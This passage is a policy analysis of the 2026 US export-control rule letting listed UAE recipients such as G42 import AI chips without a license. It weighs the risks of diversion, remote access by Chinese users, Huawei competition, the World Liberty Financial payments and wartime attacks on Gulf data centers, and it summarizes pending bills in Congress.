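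Under BIS's enforcement policy, the move to A:5 would have ended the license requirement for AI chips, but BIS kept the requirement for the UAE and exempted a list of approved recipients. An exporter needs no license if the final recipient and every end user are on the list. The old requirement still applies to anyone else in the UAE. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs points out in *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) that an unlisted Emirati company gains nothing from the new approval regime. Press reports that AI chips had become license-free for the UAE were therefore wrong about most of its companies.

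The Federal Register notice gives the list below. "STA" stands for Strategic Trade Authorization, a license exception for other sensitive goods, including some military items, satellites and thermal cameras.

| Recipient | AI chips without a license | STA | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
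| G42 and Core42 | Yes | No | April 6, 2027 |

The entry for government agencies excludes state-owned corporations, contractors and grantees. A ministry can import chips for itself, but it can't pass its exemption on to a company it hires to run a data center.

The list sets no limit on quantity. In November 2025 G42 had permission for 35,000 GB300s, and eight months later it could order as many as it could pay for and Nvidia could supply. The new exemption also lacks the security and reporting conditions that BIS attached to the earlier license. Those conditions probably still apply to the chips G42 received under that license, and G42 may voluntarily apply the same controls to newer chips. Listed companies remain subject to part 744 of the EAR, so they can still break the law by helping a forbidden customer.

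The notice mentions one more Emirati company, MGX, which is not on the list. MGX is an Abu Dhabi AI investment company that Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs. BIS wrote that it "intends to favorably review" license applications involving MGX for semiconductors and servers going to the UAE. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) stresses that this sentence is outside the regulatory text and authorizes nothing by itself. MGX still has to apply for licenses, though it is unusual for BIS to indicate its likely decision so publicly. BIS did not explain why MGX needs chips or why it singled the company out.

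The arrangement is unusual even for A:5, because the UAE belongs to none of the four multilateral export control groups that most A:5 countries belong to. BIS trusts named recipients instead of the whole country, and it may use the same design elsewhere. Morgan Lewis expects the rule to be the template if Washington considers comparable treatment for other Gulf states or strategic partners, and Jeffrey Kessler told Congress on July 14 that the administration no longer planned a general replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule.

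### How a company gets onto the list

A company that wants to join the list asks BIS for an advisory opinion. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. BIS then has five days to notify the company and, if the answer is yes, begin adding it to the list. The stated test is a case-by-case assessment of US national security and foreign policy interests, including the company's compliance record and ability to comply.

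More agencies can review ordinary license applications. Under a 1995 executive order, the Departments of Defense, State and Energy may review applications to BIS, and each has 30 days to recommend approval or denial. A department that disagrees with the outcome can take the dispute to increasingly senior committees and eventually to the president. The target for the whole process is 90 days.

BIS's UAE procedure gives Defense and Energy no stated role, and it does not provide for appeals by agencies that object. The Pentagon's views could still reach the Commerce Secretary through the national security adviser, but only if the adviser passes them on. Despite this lighter interagency review, a place on the list can cover unlimited shipments for years, whereas a normal license covers a specific transaction.

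### The April 2027 deadline and G42's ownership

G42 and Core42 have 270 days on the list. BIS explained that if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027, they will have to apply through the new procedure to keep their status. The regulation itself is stricter. It does not mention US companies, so their approval expires on that date even if they have become US companies, unless BIS gives notice otherwise.

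BIS also did not define "US company." The term could depend on where a company is incorporated, where it is headquartered, who owns most of its shares or who actually controls it. G42 could set up a Delaware holding company within days and leave Sheikh Tahnoon in charge, or sell 51% of its shares to passive American funds while keeping its management and data centers in Abu Dhabi. Neither step would necessarily give Washington more insight into who uses the chips. A sale to an American technology company that took over operations would change much more.

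Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will become "mostly owned by U.S. investors", according to Just Security. In September 2026, Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. The Next Web, summarizing that report, adds that another option was a new U.S. entity and that G42 had made no final decision. G42 declined to comment. Its American shareholders already include Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake, but their stakes evidently did not satisfy BIS. A commentator quoted by Fortune (2026) described outside capital and a possible American majority as the way for G42 to keep its "valuable access" to American AI.

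If the deadline passes without a deal or an extension, G42 will need licenses for new chips again. The rule doesn't require it to give up chips it has already installed, so it has an incentive to take delivery before April of as many as it has buildings ready for. Epoch AI thinks G42 will probably own the chips at Stargate UAE, but OpenAI and Oracle are both on the list with no expiry date, and either could still import chips for its own use there.

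## The arguments for and against the sales

Technology executives welcomed the chip deals with the Gulf, while critics in both parties feared the deals would give China a "backdoor" to American chips, according to The Cipher Brief, a national security news site. The fear is both that chips could be diverted to China and that Chinese users could access them remotely.

### Diversion

In May 2025, just after traveling to the Gulf with President Trump, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. On December 3, 2026, he acknowledged to the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). Huang maintained that Nvidia itself had followed the rules. He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times,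 *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026).

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Criminal cases show how they do it:

- In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers worth about $390 million that had gone on to Malaysia. Prosecutors said the men had lied to the suppliers about who would use them.
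- In November 2025, US prosecutors charged four people with sending about 400 A100s to China through Malaysia and Thailand.
- In December 2025, US prosecutors announced a guilty plea in a scheme involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. Workers in American warehouses had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand.

None of these cases involved the UAE, though Reuters cited an anonymous source in January 2025 who said organized smugglers had sent chips to China from the UAE, Malaysia and Singapore. There seems to be no public case of chips leaving a data center run by G42 or Microsoft. That is only mildly reassuring, because G42 received its first large shipments in 2026 and investigations take years.

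David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, argued in June 2025 that people wrongly imagined smugglers carrying AI chips in a briefcase. The server racks are eight feet tall and weigh two tons, he said, so an inspector can visit the data center and count them. This argument works well for the newest equipment, since the 35,000 GB300s that BIS approved for G42 would fill about 490 racks, which a small team could count in a day. It works less well for older chips such as the H100, which usually come in eight-chip servers that fit on a pallet.

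The American Security Project, another Washington think tank, urged Congress to support the Commerce Department's request to raise the BIS budget from $171 million to $303 million so that the agency could do this counting. Diversion is probably a smaller risk at a famous data center than at an obscure trading company in Dubai that orders a few dozen servers. The July 2026 rule kept the license requirement for such companies.

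### Remote access

Counting chips can confirm that none are missing, but it does not reveal who is using them. In 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that engineers from a Chinese company had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives and trained AI models on rented servers there.

A customer would need only a small part of a large data center. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training V3, the model on which it built its well-known R1, took 2.79 million chip-hours on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s. At the precisions common in training, a GB300 has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100. If DeepSeek had rented 1,000 GB300s, less than 3% of G42's approval, and used them equally efficiently, the sum would be:

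2.79 million ÷ 2.5 ≈ 1.1 million GB300 hours

1.1 million ÷ (1,000 × 24) ≈ 46 days

The best models of 2026 take far more computing power than V3 did, so a customer training one would be harder to overlook.

Customer checks can catch much of this. An operator can ask for company registrations, trace the owners and the source of payment, and compare a customer's stated business with its use of the chips. If a small retailer runs 1,000 chips at full load for six weeks, for example, the operator has reason to ask why. The checks work less well against a shell company with a plausible local owner, or a reseller that passes the computing power on.

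*U.S. AI Statecraft*, a CSET study (Chavez, 2025), describes the checks in the 2024 agreement between Microsoft and G42. G42 would exclude Chinese customers, and it separately committed to screening business partners against a US government list of restricted parties. A joint committee would review compliance every quarter. But the agreement appears to cover only the systems that Microsoft operates, and the screening would miss a new shell company because it would not be on any list.

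Critics also doubt that G42 should do the checking. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale* cites a Financial Times report that US intelligence officials under Biden believed China had improved its missiles with technology from G42. The intelligence is not public, so outsiders cannot judge its strength.

Just Security objected to the July rule because approved recipients no longer needed export licenses, whose conditions had limited Chinese remote access. The November rule on remote access partly addresses that objection. Its threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 200 GB300s, so renting 1,000 to a Chinese company would far exceed it. But the rule still depends on what the exporter or operator knows about its customers.

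### Location and leverage

Even if China gains nothing from the sales, critics object to building so much computing power in an autocracy. *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East*, by two fellows at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, compares this to America's past dependence on the region's oil (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025). If American companies come to rely on data centers in Abu Dhabi, the Emirati government could threaten their power supply or permits to win concessions on other issues.

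Supporters answer that American firms will run most of the chips. Under the reported May 2025 terms, those firms would have received four fifths of them. This is less reassuring given Chavez's account of who controls Stargate UAE. OpenAI and Oracle are to run the computing systems there, but G42 owns the site and operates the buildings. The project also has no equivalent of the Microsoft assurance agreement. An American operator could lock out a suspicious user or erase a model's weights from California, but it could not keep the servers running if G42 switched off the electricity.

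*Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025), a CNAS report, takes a middle position. It supports partnerships with the UAE and Saudi Arabia because strict controls could push countries toward other suppliers. But it would keep the most advanced training in the United States and its closest allies, and offer other partners computing power somewhat below that level. It also calls for safeguards to stop the Gulf states from overtaking the United States. US policy has moved toward the partnerships without adopting the limits. The July rule sets no maximum quantity for approved recipients, and the November rule dropped the controls on model weights.

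The Gulf also offers money and electricity. Egan notes that permits and energy supply are slowing construction in the United States. But Just Security estimates that construction in the UAE took an average of 22 months before the war, only about two months less than in the United States, which is a weak reason to move sensitive infrastructure abroad. Capital is a better argument, since Emirati funds can pay for projects that would otherwise compete for American investors' money.

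Leverage can also work in Washington's favor. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* describes the view that the United States could draw "swing states" away from Chinese technology with conditional chip offers. G42's break with Huawei suggests this can work. But the approach depends on Washington holding something back, and Just Security found no visible new Emirati concessions on China or Russia in exchange for the July rule. The main remaining pressure is G42's April 2027 deadline.

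### Competition from Huawei

Supporters often argue that if the United States refuses to sell chips to the UAE, China will sell them instead. The Middle East Institute warns that turning away the UAE and Saudi Arabia would create a vacuum that China "will be quick to fill". The institute has some ties to the UAE. It organized a fact-finding trip for think tank staff that the UAE embassy sponsored, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Notes from the UAE* (2025). War on the Rocks' *Silicon Statecraft* (2025) adds that each deal ties a partner to one side's technology and shuts out the other's. Once a company has written its software for Nvidia or Huawei chips, switching to the other is expensive.

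However, Huawei had few chips to sell. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler of BIS told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend AI chips that year, and that most or all would go to Chinese companies. Kessler had ordered an end to enforcement of the AI Diffusion Rule a month earlier, so he had no obvious reason to play down the Chinese threat. In September, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026.

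A 910C has a TPP of roughly 12,500. The comparison with the 500,000 chips a year in the reported UAE agreement, using the GB300's training figure of 40,000 TPP, is:

600,000 × 12,500 = 7.5 billion TPP

500,000 × 40,000 = 20 billion TPP

Even if Huawei had sent the UAE every 910C it planned to make in 2026, leaving none for China, the chips would have supplied less than 40% of the computing power that the UAE hoped to import in a year. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Huawei had offered buyers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand only a few thousand older 910B chips, and that the UAE had shown no interest.

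Huawei's position could improve. Rhodium Group cites reports that SMIC, which manufactures Huawei's chips, had raised the share of usable Ascend chips from 20% to 40% in about a year. But Huawei also depended on advanced memory from South Korea, which the United States restricted in December 2024, and its AI chips compete with its phones for SMIC's production lines. Huawei's output has probably grown since these 2025 figures. Egan expects that Chinese investment could eventually create a real alternative to American suppliers.

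The argument is therefore better as a forecast for the 2030s than as a description of the choice in 2025. It also supports selling chips but does little to justify selling them with fewer conditions, because Washington could have asked for a lot while the UAE had no other large supplier.

### World Liberty Financial and MGX

Four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, representatives of Sheikh Tahnoon signed a contract to invest $500 million in World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff. In return, a company backed by the sheikh received 49% of World Liberty. The Wall Street Journal revealed the investment a year later, and World Liberty confirmed it to Fortune (Weiss 2026, *How a ‘spy sheikh’ bought 49% of the Trump family’s flagship crypto*). The two men who signed for the Emirati side also held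 top positions at G42.

The Senate Banking Democrats, drawing on the Journal's reporting, say the first payments were at least $187 million to Trump family entities and at least $31 million to the Witkoff family. They also say that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, and its general counsel, Martin Edelman, joined World Liberty's board.

In a second deal in the spring, MGX, the investment company that Sheikh Tahnoon chairs, paid for a $2 billion stake in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with USD1, World Liberty's stablecoin. A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to exchange for a fixed amount of ordinary money, here one dollar. The issuer invests the dollars it receives and keeps the interest. Bloomberg calculated that a 4% return on the $2 billion would bring in $80 million a year, of which about $30 million would go to the Trump family. Binance's chief executive has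 said that MGX chose to pay in USD1, according to FintecDaily's *Circle 股东、孙宇晨先后起诉，特朗普家族加密生意 WLFI 争议不断* (2026).

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, has led the criticism. She called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the July 2026 rule, which promised favorable treatment for MGX's applications, according to the CNBC report *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). The committee's Democrats list ten decisions since early 2025 that benefited the UAE, including the end of the AI Diffusion Rule and the approval of chips for G42. They say these decisions "raise the possibility" of a pay-to-play scheme.

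World Liberty calls any claim of a connection with the chip decisions "100% false". The White House says that Trump's children manage his assets in a trust and that he has no conflicts of interest. That reply addresses who makes the business decisions, but not whether Trump's family gains when World Liberty does well.

The payments, their timing and the overlap in personnel are well documented, but no public evidence shows that anyone offered chips in exchange for the payments. The New York Times reached the same conclusion in September 2025 after a long investigation. It also reported that Witkoff had argued inside the government for giving the UAE chips while his family's company was doing business with Sheikh Tahnoon.

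Some of the record fits poorly with a simple trade of the World Liberty investment for chips. G42 waited ten months after the investment for its first large approval. Saudi Arabia's Humain, which had no reported stake in World Liberty, received an identical approval the same day. The end of the AI Diffusion Rule also benefited well over a hundred other countries. The sentence about MGX in the July rule is harder to explain.

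On October 22, 2026, a shareholder in Circle, which issues a competing stablecoin, sued Trump, Witkoff and World Liberty on Circle's behalf. He argues that the two Emirati deals broke the Constitution's ban on unapproved payments from foreign states to federal officeholders, and wants Trump to disclose any other foreign cryptocurrency payments. World Liberty says it follows all US laws (Henderson, 2026, *Trump Crypto Lawsuit Targets $2B in UAE Deals*). The case concerns the payments and the harm to Circle, so a court could decide it without ruling on the chips.

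### The war with Iran

BIS also justified the July rule by citing the UAE's help in the war with Iran and decades of earlier cooperation against Iran and the armed groups it supports, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026). Governments often reward wartime partners, and the UAE had taken real risks. But its help against Iran is little evidence of whether a data center operator can recognize a disguised Chinese customer.

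The war also added weight to an old worry about the security of data centers in the Gulf. Iran's attacks in March 2026 damaged Amazon data centers in Bahrain as well as the UAE. Just Security's assessment of the July rule reports that Amazon's servers in both countries had been offline since early March, and that Iranian missiles struck the Bahrain sites again in July after a ceasefire collapsed. Cloud companies usually guard against the loss of one building by keeping copies in others nearby, but this works much less well against an enemy that can hit several buildings in the same week than against a fire or a power failure.

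A Just Security analysis also estimated how the war affects the economics of a data center in the UAE. It assumed a six-month construction delay, a 10% rise in building costs excluding the computers, and war insurance at 0.5% of the capital cost each year, or $150 million a year on a $30 billion project. Under those assumptions, the expected return fell below that of a data center in the United States. The estimate comes from the analysis's own model, but the analysis describes its assumptions as relatively conservative, and they were made before planners reportedly considered underground sites.

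Supporters could reply that the attacks give Washington more reason to defend the UAE, and that smaller, scattered sites would be harder to destroy. Defending the country and scattering the sites would both cost money, and inspectors would have more places to visit if the sites were scattered.

### Congress

Congress has concentrated on China. The three main bills, which Al-Eqtisadiah's *الكونجرس يخطو نحو تشديد قيود مبيعات رقائق الذكاء الاصطناعي للصين* (2026) names, would affect the UAE mostly indirectly:

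- The **AI Overwatch Act** would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Washington currently allows China to buy the older H200 case by case.
- The **Chip Security Act**, as its sponsors introduced it in 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. This would matter most for the UAE, because the July rule has no such requirement for approved recipients.
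- The **MATCH Act** aims at the equipment that China uses to make chips, including machines from the Dutch company ASML. If it worked, it would also limit how many chips Huawei could offer the Gulf.

None of them would restore a cap on sales to the UAE.

Lawmakers moved in July 2026 to put the three measures into the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On December 3, Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the measures needed from congressional leaders, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). As of December 4, leaders had not released the final text, and both chambers still had to vote on it.

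Scott's committee has also authorized a subpoena for Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on December 17, as Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing*. The committee's recent questions have focused on Nvidia and smuggling to China, but the hearing would give Warren a chance to ask Lutnick under oath about G42 and MGX.
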